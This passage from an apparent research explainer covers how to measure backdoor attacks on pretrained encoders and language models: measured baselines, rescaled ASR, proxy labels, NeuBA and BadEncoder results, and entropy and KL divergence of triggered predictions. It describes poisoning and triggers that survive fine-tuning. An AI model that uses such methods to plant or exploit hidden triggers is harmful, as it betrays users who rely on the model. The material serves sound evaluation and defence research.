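The frequency of the digit 1 is only part of the explanation. Repeating the test with the same target on two public encoders gave baselines of 32.28% for Google's ImageNet encoder and 20.79% for CLIP with a trained head. The digit is equally common in all these tests, so its frequency can't explain why the baselines range from 20.79% to 46.11%. The two highest baselines belong to the least accurate classifiers, which were right on fewer than 60% of ordinary SVHN images. These classifiers may have defaulted to the most common digit when uncertain. The white trigger square may also have made them more likely to predict "1", since it covered about 10% of the image in their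 tests but only 5% in the tests with the public encoders. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to know how often the clean classifiers predicted "1" without the trigger.

The highest baseline comes from CLIP with class names in place of a trained head. It classified only 11.73% of SVHN images correctly, but it assigned 53.55% of the triggered images to the target, which here was the digit 0.

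A measured baseline is safer than one calculated from the number of classes. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* judged one attack, PoisonedEncoder, a failure because its ASR never exceeded the random baseline. That baseline is a fair approximation for CIFAR-10, but it can be off by several points, since Yang and colleagues measured 17.02% for a clean model on the same dataset. It would be off by much more on SVHN.

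### Plain difference or rescaled share

The simplest way to use the baseline is to subtract it. In the truck example, the backdoored classifier labels 70% of the triggered animals as trucks and the control labels 10% as trucks, a difference of 60 percentage points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this difference as a measure called the attack success rate difference (ASRD). They define it as an absolute value, which is a drawback because a backdoored model that sends fewer inputs to the target than the clean model would also receive a positive score.

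Experiments on language models fine-tuned with poisoned data show how much a backdoor's measured effect can depend on the comparison with a clean model. One attack uses a writing style as its trigger, which requires rewriting the whole sentence, for example as poetry. On SST-2 its ASR was 93.35%, but a clean model already assigned 79.45% of the rewritten sentences to the target class, a difference of 13.9 points. An attack with a conventional inserted trigger had an ASR of 100%, compared with 8.92% for a clean model, a difference of 91.1 points.

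Shen, Jiang and colleagues found two reasons for the high baseline. By their test, 21.1% of the rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and the model often got these wrong. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the sentence's meaning so that the target label was now correct. These cases are errors in the test set rather than the model, and no measure based on the original labels can detect them without a control.

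The plain difference has a ceiling, however. If the baseline is 37.53%, even a perfect attack can add only 62.47 points. A reader who compared plain differences in Jia and colleagues' results would think that the backdoor transferred much better to traffic signs (95.85 points) than to house numbers (61.61 points). Dividing by the room that the baseline leaves removes this effect:

rescaled ASR = (ASR − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

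Both tasks then score 98.6%. The formula is the same one that recovered r from the conventional ASR, with the measured baseline replacing the target class's share of the test set. It gives the share of images outside the target class in the control that the backdoor moved into it, provided that the backdoored classifier also assigns to the target every image that the control does. In the truck example, this share is (0.70 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 66.7%. The flip rate happens to be the same, but it compares one classifier's outputs with and without the trigger, while this formula compares two classifiers.

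Rescaling also has a problem when the baseline is high, because it divides by a small number. On a hate-speech dataset, the poetry attack had ASRs of 90.04% and 92.13% with two language models, against baselines of 88.55% and 89.45%. The plain differences are 1.5 and 2.7 points, small enough to be noise. The rescaled values are 13% and 25%, which suggest a weak backdoor with the first model and one about twice as strong with the second.

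The rescaled value can also be high when the attacker hardly needed a backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested triggers optimised to fool image classifiers in general. It reports that triggers computed on a network of the same design as the victim sent 75.52% of images to the target in a clean classifier and 96.52% in one trained on poisoned data. For triggers computed on a different design, the rates were 40.89% and 81.57%. The backdoor added 21.0 points in the first case and 40.7 in the second, but rescaling reverses the order, giving 85.8% and 68.8%. The plain difference is a better measure of how much an attacker gained by tampering with the model. The rescaled value is more useful for comparing how completely a backdoor works on tasks with different baselines. Readers can compute both measures if a paper publishes the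 two rates.

### When accuracy and target counts disagree

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) published the complete set of comparisons, reporting accuracy and a target count for clean and backdoored encoders, each with and without the trigger. They trained encoders by five methods on unlabelled images, a few of which carried the trigger, and then trained a linear head on clean labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes. The target count is the number of false positives, meaning images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. The results below are averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger.

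| Method | Control accuracy, without → with trigger (%) | Backdoored accuracy, without → with trigger (%) | Net fall | False positives with trigger, control | False positives with trigger, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 72.9 → 66.4 | 72.7 → 40.2 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 1,872.2 |
| MSF | 67.5 → 63.0 | 68.4 → 40.6 | 23.3 | 14.2 | 1,491.4 |
| MoCo v2 | 62.2 → 57.5 | 61.6 → 51.0 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 605.9 |
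| RotNet | 40.1 → 34.6 | 40.6 → 26.6 | 8.5 | 35.4 | 31.5 |
| Jigsaw | 36.0 → 31.2 | 35.1 → 30.5 | −0.2 | 48.0 | 45.5 |

In the BYOL control, the trigger lowers the clean classifier's accuracy by 6.5 points but barely changes the number of false positives (16.4 without the trigger, 16.9 with it), so it doesn't steer predictions towards the target. Accuracy and ASR therefore need separate controls.

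Poisoned training made the RotNet encoder more vulnerable to the trigger, but the extra errors went to classes other than the target. Measured by false positives, the attack failed completely, and Saha and colleagues group RotNet with Jigsaw as a method that the targeted attack hardly affects. Yet RotNet's net fall in accuracy is larger than that of MoCo v2, where the backdoor produced some 600 false positives. A user of the RotNet encoder would still have a classifier that fails when the patch appears.

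They also tried an untargeted attack on MoCo v2 by putting triggers on images of random classes. Averaged over five triggers, accuracy fell from 49.42% to 41.70% in the backdoored classifier and from 50.34% to 46.63% in the control, a net fall of 4.0 points. Most of that came from one trigger, which had a net fall of 14.5 points, while the other four had net falls of between 0.1 and 3.2 points.

Target counts vary just as widely. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a later study with the same kind of design, reports an average of 703.3 false positives in backdoored models (standard deviation 626.1), compared with 30.7 in clean ones (standard deviation 19.2). The attack clearly works on average, but a test with a single trigger and target could have measured almost any strength.

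### Clean accuracy and usefulness

People are unlikely to use a backdoored model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. Researchers therefore compare the backdoored downstream classifier's accuracy on clean inputs with that of the control. Jia and colleagues call the first figure backdoored accuracy and the second clean accuracy. Despite its name, backdoored accuracy is measured on images without the trigger.

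Most attacks pass this test easily. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 86.99% for clean models and 84.63% for backdoored ones over 16 combinations of dataset and model. That attack poisons the training data, and the averages cover only low to moderate amounts of poison. Larger amounts reduced clean accuracy significantly. BadPre's worst result was on RTE, another test of logical relations between sentences, where the backdoored model scored 60.65% on ordinary text and the clean one 65.70%. That loss also inflates BadPre's score as an attack. On triggered text the backdoored model scored 19.1 points below the clean one, but about 5 of those points were already lost on ordinary text, so the net fall was 14.1.

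A rise in clean accuracy is also a warning sign. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with the CIFAR-10 encoder, the backdoored classifiers were within one point of the control on GTSRB and STL-10. On SVHN they were about ten points more accurate, with 69.32% against 58.50% when SVHN was the attacker's chosen task. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training to plant the backdoor improved the features for these noisy images. If so, the SVHN baseline of 37.53% comes from a weaker classifier than the backdoored one, and a matched control might have a lower baseline.

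Equal clean accuracy doesn't mean that a model is safe. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reported ASRs between 96.67% and 100% in simple image classifiers trained on poisoned data, while their accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits changed by at most 1.15 points. In their STL-10 experiments, Jia and colleagues modified the encoder with and without the part of the training that ties the trigger to the target class. Without that part, the resulting classifier had 76.48% clean accuracy and an ASR of 9.48%. With it, clean accuracy was 76.18% and the ASR was 99.73%.

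## Proxy labels when the target class is absent

Suppose a second user takes the backdoored encoder from the truck example and builds a classifier with the labels cat, dog and horse. The attacker's target class is still "truck". The formula for ASR counts predictions of "truck", which this classifier can't output, so the result would be 0% for any encoder, with or without a backdoor. The ASR towards "truck" is therefore undefined here, and reporting it as zero in a table would mislead the reader.

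When the downstream task doesn't include the attacker's target class, a tester who still wants a measurement has to treat another downstream label, called a proxy label, as the target. The formulas for ASR and flip rate stay the same, with the proxy label in place of t.

The second user's test set has 100 images of each animal. Without the trigger, the classifier labels 90 images of each animal correctly and mislabels 5 as each of the other two animals. Suppose the new head gives the label "horse" to the region of feature space that the first user's head labelled "truck", so the earlier "truck" predictions become "horse" predictions.

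| True class | Predicted cat with trigger | Predicted dog with trigger | Predicted horse with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Dog | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Horse | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| All images | 30 | 30 | 240 |

With "horse" as the proxy label, 150 of the 200 cats and dogs count as successes, for an ASR of 75%. If these include the 10 that the classifier labeled "horse" even without the trigger, the flip rate is 140/200, or 70%.

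### Ways of choosing the label

A tester can choose a proxy label in several ways:

- give the classifier an input that contains only the trigger, and take the label it returns,
- take the label that the classifier gives most often to triggered test inputs,
- take the downstream class closest to the attacker's class, in meaning or in features,
- compute the success rate for every label and keep the highest.

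In the animal example, all of these methods could lead to "horse", but they differ in when the tester chooses the label. With a trigger-only input or a comparison of classes, the tester chooses it before looking at the triggered test inputs. Choosing the most frequent label, or the one with the highest success rate, inflates the score because it uses the same predictions that are later scored.

The most frequently predicted label also has the highest attack success rate (ASR) if the ASR counts all images, but it may not if the ASR excludes images whose true class is the label being scored. Suppose a test set has 900 healthy and 100 tumor images, the trigger does nothing, and the classifier mislabels 10% of the healthy images and 5% of the tumor images. The classifier predicts "healthy" most often, for 815 images, but the ASR with those images excluded is only 5% for "healthy" and 10% for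 "tumor". On unbalanced data the most frequent label is often just the largest class, so it is safer to compare labels by the share of images from other classes that the classifier assigns to each one.

Papers use various names for the chosen label. Zhang and colleagues, who built the NeuBA attack, call it the trigger's target label, even though the attacker didn't pick it. Related work also uses the word "proxy" in other ways. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues use "proxy class" for a class in the attacker's label set that stands in for one of the victim's classes, which is the reverse of a proxy label. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues use "proxy dataset" for the data on which the attacker prepares the backdoor.

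### NeuBA's protocol

NeuBA ties each of its triggers to a fixed feature vector, so there is no attacker's class to count. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed a rule for finding the label, and they applied it to both language and image models. The language models were BERT and RoBERTa, and the image models were VGGNet and ViT. Each model had six triggers, which were rare text tokens for language and small chessboard patches for images. The test went as follows:

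1. Fine-tune the backdoored model on clean data from the downstream task.
2. Give the resulting classifier an input that contains only the trigger, and record the predicted label c.
3. Add the trigger to the test inputs whose true label isn't c.
4. Divide the number that the classifier labels c by the number of inputs tested.
5. Repeat with five random seeds for fine-tuning.

The second step makes the label independent of the test data. Evidence of a backdoor comes from the fourth step, where the trigger has to overcome the content of real inputs. The second step can't provide that evidence, because even a clean classifier will return some label for a patch on an empty background.

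All three image tasks had two classes: organic or recyclable waste, cats or dogs, and "give way" or "keep right" signs. NeuBA had an ASR of 100.0% towards both labels on each task, with both VGGNet and ViT. With BERT, its ASR ranged from 91.9% to 100.0% over the six labels of three language tasks.

As with other fixed-vector attacks, the label a trigger produces changes with the fine-tuning seed. A trigger that produces "spam" in one run may produce "not spam" in the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore report "the best ASR on each label in different seeds".

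That description is ambiguous, but the published standard deviation helps to clarify it. On OLID, an offensive-language test, the ASR of BERT towards "toxic" is 91.92% with a standard deviation of 16.17 points. A single best value over all seeds would have no standard deviation, so the best trigger for each label was most likely chosen within each seed and the results averaged over the five seeds.

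The individual results can be inferred from the same two numbers. The average is 8.08 points short of 100%, and the standard deviation is twice that. If four of five values are 100% and the fifth is lower by d, the average falls short by d/5 and the standard deviation (with division by five) is 2d/5, which gives the same ratio. So four seeds apparently had an ASR of 100% and the fifth about 60%. For positive reviews on SST-2, the average of 93.05% and standard deviation of 13.69 points suggest four seeds near 100% and one near 66%, so neither average describes any of the classifiers well.

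Taking the best trigger also hides the weak ones. When Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model its developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, one symbol had an ASR of 98.7% and another only 24.4%. An attacker can choose between triggers, because a few queries to the finished classifier will show which one works, but can't choose between seeds, because the user trains and deploys only one classifier. The ASR of the best trigger within a seed is therefore a fair measure of the danger, but picking the best seed as well only shows how the attack does when the attacker is lucky.

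### When every trigger lands on the same label

Six triggers may not be enough to target both labels of a two-class task. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image tests on a VGGNet with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to stabilise training. All six triggers produced "organic" on the waste task and "give way" on the traffic signs. The ASR was 100.0% for each of these labels, and the paper shows a dash for "recyclable" and "keep right".

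The dash is the right entry because no trigger mapped to those labels, so there were no triggered inputs from which to compute their success rate. Readers could take a zero to mean that the attack targeted "recyclable" and failed. Averaging that zero with the 100% would make the backdoor look half as strong as it was without batch normalization, even though each trigger still worked perfectly towards the label it mapped to.

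If each trigger independently produced either label with equal probability, all six would produce the same label in about 3% of runs. They did so on two of the three tasks, which suggests a common cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the batch-normalization parameters were much larger than in clean models, and guess that the backdoor is stored there and becomes biased when the data change. They saw the same behavior in other models with batch normalization, such as ResNet. On cats and dogs, the triggers could still produce both labels, but the ASR fell to 53.7% for "cat" and 80.0% for "dog".

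A clean control would help here, because a clean VGGNet may also tend to assign one particular label to images with an odd patch. The paper reports the clean model's accuracy but not its ASR. The nearest substitute is the Softmax Attack, which leaves the pretrained model untouched and searches for inputs that push classifiers built on it towards a label. With the ordinary VGGNet, it moved 92.2% of the cats to "dog" but only 25.6% of the dogs to "cat". Those triggers were optimised and NeuBA's were not, so these rates can't serve as a baseline for NeuBA, but they show how much the rate without a backdoor can depend on the label.

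All six NeuBA tasks are binary, including traffic sign classification, which used only two of the 43 classes. The NeuBA paper predicts the same performance with more classes, because the link between a trigger and its vector doesn't depend on the number of classes. This is a reasonable argument that inputs with the same trigger will share a label, but the attacker may still have no trigger for the label he wants. The paper acknowledges that NeuBA is hard to apply when there are more classes than triggers.

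### How many labels a set of triggers reaches

Shen and colleagues tested this directly with tasks of four and nine classes. They call the fixed vector of each trigger a predefined output representation, and they too define a trigger's label as the one that the fine-tuned classifier gives to the trigger alone. They then measured target label coverage, the percentage of a task's labels that at least one trigger maps to:

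coverage = #{labels that at least one trigger maps to} / C

They compared two arrangements of the vectors, both made up of blocks of +1 and −1. In the graded arrangement, the vectors go from all −1 to all +1, changing one block at a time. In the corner arrangement, the vectors are all the combinations of signs, like the corners of a cube. The corner arrangement is based on the idea that a vector and its opposite tend to fall on different sides of a classifier's boundaries.

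If each of k triggers mapped to one of C labels at random and independently, the expected coverage would be 1 − (1 − 1/C)^k. This is the chance baseline for the measured values below, which are averages over ten repetitions of pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Task | Classes | Arrangement | Triggers | Measured coverage (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | Graded | 9 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
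| AGNews | 4 | Corners | 8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Subjects | 4 | Graded | 9 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Subjects | 4 | Corners | 8 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| YouTube | 9 | Graded | 9 | 45.6 | 65.4 |
| YouTube | 9 | Corners | 8 | 67.8 | 61.0 |
| YouTube | 9 | Graded | 17 | 58 | 86.5 |
| YouTube | 9 | Corners | 16 | 82 | 84.8 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the corner arrangement reaches more labels than the graded one, and take this as support for their view that the class regions are spread evenly through the output space. However, the corner arrangement reaches only about as many labels as random landing would. The graded arrangement reaches far fewer, presumably because neighbouring vectors are so alike that they often get the same label. The design does not steer any particular trigger to a particular label.

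For an attacker who wants one specific label, coverage is roughly the chance of having a trigger for it. On the YouTube task with eight triggers, that chance is about two in three. Coverage doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, though. A trigger may be classified as "sports" on its own but fail to change the predicted label to "sports" when inserted into a long text about music, so a tester also needs the ASR for each trigger.

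### Matching the attacker's class to a downstream class

Some attacks tie the trigger to the features of a real class, such as trucks, rather than to an arbitrary vector. For these attacks, it makes sense to ask which downstream class most resembles the attacker's. A person can sometimes answer from the class names, since "lorry" is an obvious match for "truck" and "large vehicle" is a decent one. Names don't help if the downstream classes are all animals.

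The classifier's own behavior can replace the names. Inkawhich and colleagues developed a method for this in their work on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. They run ordinary images of each class a on the attacker's side through the victim's classifier and record how often each downstream label b comes back:

M(a, b) = #{images of class a that the classifier labels b} / #{images of class a}

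They call the resulting table a class correspondence matrix. To find a proxy label for a backdoor that targets the truck class, a tester would run clean photographs of trucks through the animal classifier and take the label b with the largest M(truck, b). This requires no triggered images, so the choice can't favor a label that happened to do well in the attack.

To test the method, they grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and divided these between the attacker's model and the victim's, 15 each, with no class in common. Many of the matches were intuitive. Victim classifiers often labelled beetles and other insects "spider", and trains and boats "large vehicle". In the easier of the two divisions tested, dogs mostly matched other dogs. The authors attribute these matches partly to shared shapes and textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes.

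A classifier without a "none of these" option has to give a truck some label, so there is always a most common label for trucks, even when it means little. If the classifier labels truck photographs as cat, dog and horse in nearly equal numbers, there is no good proxy label. Even a clear match shows only how the classifier labels real trucks. The trigger's features may resemble trucks in general or just one photograph of a truck, and the classifier may label that photograph differently from most trucks.

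*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also studies adversarial examples on clean encoders, and uses a single image as the reference. The attacker picks a "threat image" and alters other images until the encoder gives them nearly the same features. An altered image counts as a success if the downstream classifier gives it the same label as the threat image, whether or not that label is correct. The same rule works for a backdoor built around a reference image, even when that image's true class is missing from the new task.

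*Dormant Backdoor* (2026) counts predictions of a target class on image classification datasets that the attacker never saw. Li and colleagues prepared a backdoor with ImageNet, and the user then fine-tuned the model on one of five other datasets: general objects, flowers, food, pets or scenes. The target was the first class of each dataset. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% on all five, up from less than 1%.

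Fixing the target by its position in a list prevents anyone from picking whichever label scores best afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the trigger lands on the class in that position. The five datasets have between 37 and 397 classes, so a trigger that landed on an arbitrary label in each would hit the first class of all five by chance less than once in a billion attempts. Something must have tied the trigger to those classes. Li and colleagues argue that a concept such as "dog" has similar features across datasets. That would account for a target class that the datasets share, but a list of foods and a list of scenes have no common first entry. They don't explain how the class used to prepare the backdoor relates to the class counted afterwards. Until that is clear, the scores are better evidence that triggered images converge on one label than that an attacker could choose the label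 without knowing the task.

### Three photographs of a truck

Even when the attacker's target class is present, a downstream classifier may give triggered inputs another label. Jia and colleagues designed BadEncoder to make the features of triggered images resemble those of a reference image from the target class. In one test they used three photographs of trucks from the internet as reference images, separately and then together. The downstream task was STL-10, which has ten classes including "truck", and the clean control assigned 10.38% of the triggered images to "truck".

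| Reference image | Accuracy without trigger (%) | ASR towards "truck" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| Truck 1 | 76.10 | 11.64 |
| Truck 2 | 75.63 | 0.23 |
| All three | 75.33 | 99.24 |

The attack, trigger and target class were the same in each row, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Jia and colleagues explain that the downstream classifier recognises Truck 0 as a truck but misclassifies the other two. The trigger may therefore make images resemble the reference, as the attacker intended, even when the head misclassifies the reference.

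For Truck 2, the ASR of 0.23% is too low to come from a missing backdoor and is evidence that the trigger has a strong effect. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, 800 of which show trucks, and Jia and colleagues count all 8,000, so a trigger that did nothing would score roughly 10%. The reported ASR corresponds to 18 images, and even if all 18 were trucks, the classifier gave the other 782 trucks a different label when they carried the trigger.

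Truck 1 is harder to interpret. Its 11.64% is close to the control's 10.38%, so the trigger might have had no effect on the classifier. Alternatively, the triggered images might lie near a boundary, with about one in nine classified as "truck" and the rest going to the label of the misclassified photograph. Counts for the other nine labels would distinguish between these explanations, but the results don't include them.

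A tester could resolve the question by classifying the reference photograph first. If Truck 1 is classified as "car", for example, the tester counts the triggered images labelled "car" and compares the result with the control. A rate near 100% would mean that the backdoor had survived intact but led to a class the attacker didn't intend. It would still be correct to report 11.64% for "truck", because that figure measures the attacker's success, while the rate for "car" measures whether the backdoor in the encoder is intact.

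Lei and colleagues' results show how accuracy can help when the per-label counts are missing. They prepared their attack with CIFAR-10 and tested it on a dataset of ten kinds of animals. With an encoder trained by a method called MoCo v3, the classifier gave 21.20% of the altered images the threat image's label and still classified 55.39% correctly. With the related MoCo v2+, it gave 26.72% that label but classified only 14.42% correctly. The attack looks similarly weak on both encoders if we count only the threat image's label, but with MoCo v2+ at least 58.86% of the altered images got labels that were neither correct nor the threat image's. Without the full counts, we can't tell whether those images gathered on one other label or scattered over several.

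Other backdoors depend on reference images in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, note that their attack, CorruptEncoder, becomes less successful when the downstream classifier misclassifies the reference object. When they left out most of the random image changes normally used in pretraining, the clean model's accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 60.8% to 44.2%, and the attack's ASR fell from 89.9% to 69.3%. They attribute the lower ASR to the less accurate classifier misclassifying the reference objects. If they are right, some of the 20-point drop comes from triggered images that still get the same label as the reference object, which ASR doesn't count because that label is no longer the target class. A variant of the attack that also pulls the reference objects towards the rest of their class had an ASR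 of 97.8% on the same task with normal pretraining.

### How the choice inflates the score

If a tester looks for the receiving label by computing the share of triggered inputs assigned to each label and reports the largest share, the result will be too high even when the trigger does nothing.

Suppose there is no backdoor, each of N predictions is independent, and all C labels are equally likely. Each label then receives a share of 1/C on average, but the tester reports whichever came out on top. With the normal approximation, the expected value of the largest share is

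1/C + m / √(C × N)

where m is the average of the largest of C independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two labels and 1.54 for ten.

| Test images | Largest share, 2 labels (%) | Largest share, 10 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.6 | 16.9 |
| 200 | 52.8 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 51.3 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 50.4 | 10.5 |

With ten labels and 1,000 images, choosing the label with the largest share adds about 1.5 points to a true rate of 10%. With 50 images it adds nearly 7 points, and a tester could easily mistake the resulting 17% for a weak backdoor. Searching over seeds as well raises the measured rate further. If five independent seeds each produce ten shares, the largest of the fifty is on average about 12% with 1,000 images and 20% with 50.

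These figures can't explain a result like NeuBA's. When a binary task is scored without inputs of the chosen label, a trigger with no effect scores about the same as the classifier's ordinary error rate. Choosing among six triggers and five seeds can't raise that score from 7% to 100%. The bias matters for low scores, where it is unclear whether any of the backdoor's effect survived.

Real classifiers also depart from this model in a way that matters more than sampling noise. Their predictions depend on the images' content, and the trigger may resemble one of the classes. On SVHN, Jia and colleagues' clean encoders already favored the digit 1. A tester who looked for the most frequent label would very likely have picked 1 too and, without a control, attributed the predictions on up to 46% of the test set to a backdoor. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error, because the preference for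 1 doesn't come from sampling noise.

### Removing the bias

To correct for sampling noise, the tester divides the triggered inputs at random into two halves, chooses the label on one half and computes the score on the other. If all ten labels are equally likely, the chosen label's expected share of the second half is 10%, whatever the size of the test set. The estimate is noisier because it uses fewer images, but swapping the halves and averaging the two scores recovers most of the lost precision.

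The split also helps check for a backdoor, since the two halves almost always agree on the winning label when the backdoor is strong, but only about one time in ten when there is no backdoor and ten labels are equally likely. In the animal example, where 80% of all triggered images are classified as "horse", that label wins in both halves of any reasonable split. The data doesn't need to be split if the label comes from a trigger-only input or a reference image, since neither uses the test predictions.

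Splitting the data doesn't correct for a label that the classifier predicts often even without the backdoor, because that label will have the highest rate in both halves. Correcting for it requires the clean control, which should go through the same search. Suppose that in the animal task, a control built on a clean encoder labels 16 of the 200 triggered cats and dogs "horse" (8%) and 24 of the 200 triggered cats and horses "dog" (12%), and that 12% is its highest rate for any label. The backdoored classifier's ASR of 75% towards "horse" is then 67 points above the control's rate for the same label and 63 points above the control's highest rate.

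The difference is unimportant for a backdoor this strong, but it can decide the outcome for a weak one. Suppose neither encoder has a backdoor and the test set has 50 images and ten equally likely labels. The label the first classifier predicts most often gets about 17% of its predictions, while the control predicts that same label about 10% of the time, so the comparison shows a 7-point effect where there is none. If the control is instead scored on its own most frequent label, it also gets about 17%, and the effect disappears. The fixed-label comparison is still worth reporting because it shows how much the backdoor increased a particular prediction, but it is fair only if the label was chosen without looking at the scored images.

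The tester should choose a label separately for each seed and report every result. In the invented results below, the user repeats training five times on the same backdoored encoder, and the tester uses a trigger-only input to choose the label each time.

| Seed | Label of the trigger alone | ASR towards that label (%) | ASR towards "horse" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horse | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | Dog | 74 | 4 |
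| 3 | Horse | 78 | 78 |
| 4 | Horse | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | Dog | 31 | 4 |

A tester who kept "horse" from the first run would report an average of 46.6% and might think the backdoor had vanished in two runs. Choosing the label again for each run gives an average of 66% and shows that the second run was as vulnerable as the first. Reporting only the best result, 78%, would hide the one run in which the backdoor actually became much weaker.

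## How concentrated the triggered predictions are

A proxy label reduces the classifier's response to one class, which the tester has to choose. The tester can instead measure how strongly all the classifier's predictions on triggered inputs concentrate on a few classes. This requires neither a target class nor the true labels.

### Largest share, entropy and KL divergence

Let pⱼ be the share of triggered inputs that the classifier labels j, and qⱼ the share of the same inputs that it labels j without the trigger. The simplest measure is the biggest of the triggered shares:

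largest predicted share = maxⱼ pⱼ

With C labels, it ranges from 1/C, when the predictions are spread evenly, to 100%, when every input gets the same label.

Entropy takes all the shares into account:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The entropy H of the predicted labels is zero when every input gets the same label and ln C when the predictions are spread evenly over all C classes. With natural logarithms, H is in nats. Raising e to the power H gives a rough count of the labels in use.

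Neither measure depends on what the classifier predicted without the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero if the trigger leaves every label's share unchanged, and it has no fixed upper limit. A label that receives no triggered inputs adds nothing to the sum.

In the truck example, the classifier predicts each of the four labels for 25% of the images without the trigger. With the trigger, it predicts "truck" for 77.5% of the images and each of the three animals for 7.5%.

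| Measure | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted share | 25% | 77.5% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39 nats) | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| KL divergence from the clean predictions (nats) | 0 | 0.61 |

An entropy of 0.78 nats is equivalent to an even spread over about 2.2 labels instead of four. "Truck" contributes 0.775 × ln(0.775/0.25) = 0.88 to the KL divergence, and each animal label subtracts 0.09. Because the clean predictions are spread evenly here, the divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the measured entropy, 1.39 − 0.78 = 0.61. The two measures provide different information only when the clean predictions are uneven.

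All three measures depend on the number of labels. The second user's classifier, which has only the labels cat, dog and horse, has a top share of 80%, larger than the first classifier's. Its KL divergence is smaller, at 0.46 nats, mostly because the maximum for three evenly predicted labels is 1.10 nats.

### Backdoors planted for one task and tested on another

*The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such measurements. It examines what a backdoor does when a user adapts the model to a task the attacker hadn't planned for. An attacker may have reason to worry about this, since strange outputs on an unrelated task could reveal the backdoor.

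They planted backdoors in the language models BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. The trigger was the word "Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter" in place of the first word of a text. The planted label was positive or negative sentiment for film reviews, or one of four topics for news. The attack success rate on the planted task was above 99%.

They then discarded the head, froze the encoder, and trained a new head for each of several unrelated tasks. They ran every test text with and without the trigger word and compared the two label distributions. DBPedia, the task with the most classes, sorts short descriptions into 14 categories and has 1,000 test texts per category. The results below are for BERT.

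| Trigger and planted label | Class receiving most triggered texts | Its share without trigger (%) | Its share with trigger (%) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, negative | Animal | 6.09 | 99.88 | 2.7886 |
| Trump, sports | Athlete | 7.98 | 99.99 | 2.5269 |
| Trump, business | Company | 10.82 | 100.00 | 2.2236 |
| Twitter, positive | Album | 15.96 | 100.00 | 1.8353 |
| Trump, sci/tech | Animal | 17.01 | 98.87 | 1.7166 |
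| Bolshevik, world | Office Holder | 20.41 | 100.00 | 1.5893 |
| Bolshevik, negative | Company | 6.66 | 60.93 | 1.5539 |
| Trump, positive | Album | 19.24 | 80.84 | 0.9628 |

In most of these settings, the classifier gives nearly every triggered text the same label, although nobody trained it to connect the trigger with any DBPedia class.

The receiving class sometimes has an obvious connection to the planted label. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is acceptable English, BERT models mostly classified triggered sentences as acceptable when the planted label was "positive" and as unacceptable when it was "negative". On a task that classifies text as female, male or gender-neutral, both planted labels led mainly to "female". On DBPedia, "business" led to Company and "sports" to Athlete, but "sci/tech" led to Animal for no clear reason. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity of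 meaning isn't the root cause. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a later article covering three language models and 15 datasets, also describes triggered outputs as collapsing into arbitrary classes.

Even a backdoor without a target class can concentrate triggered predictions in one class downstream. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to give triggered news stories random wrong topics, which cut its accuracy on them from 92.2% to 2.1%. When they put a sentiment head on the same encoder, the resulting classifier gave 99.3% of triggered film reviews the same label, up from 51.8% without the trigger.

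But the effect isn't universal. In a test on ten other tasks, including spam detection and sorting medical documents, BART backdoored with "Trump" and "positive" had a KL divergence below 0.05 on eight. The same backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.96% on its own task. With "negative" planted instead, the divergence was above 0.5 on seven of the ten.

### How the clean predictions affect KL divergence

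The DBPedia results also show why KL divergence is a poor scale for ranking backdoors. If every triggered input lands on one class with clean share q, all the other terms vanish and the formula reduces to

D = ln(1/q) = −ln q

The score for a complete collapse onto one class therefore depends only on how often the classifier predicted that class beforehand. In the BERT model that sent triggered texts to Animal, that class had a clean share of 6.09%, so a complete collapse onto it would score 2.80. Album had a clean share of 17.44% in the same model, so a complete collapse onto it would score only 1.75.

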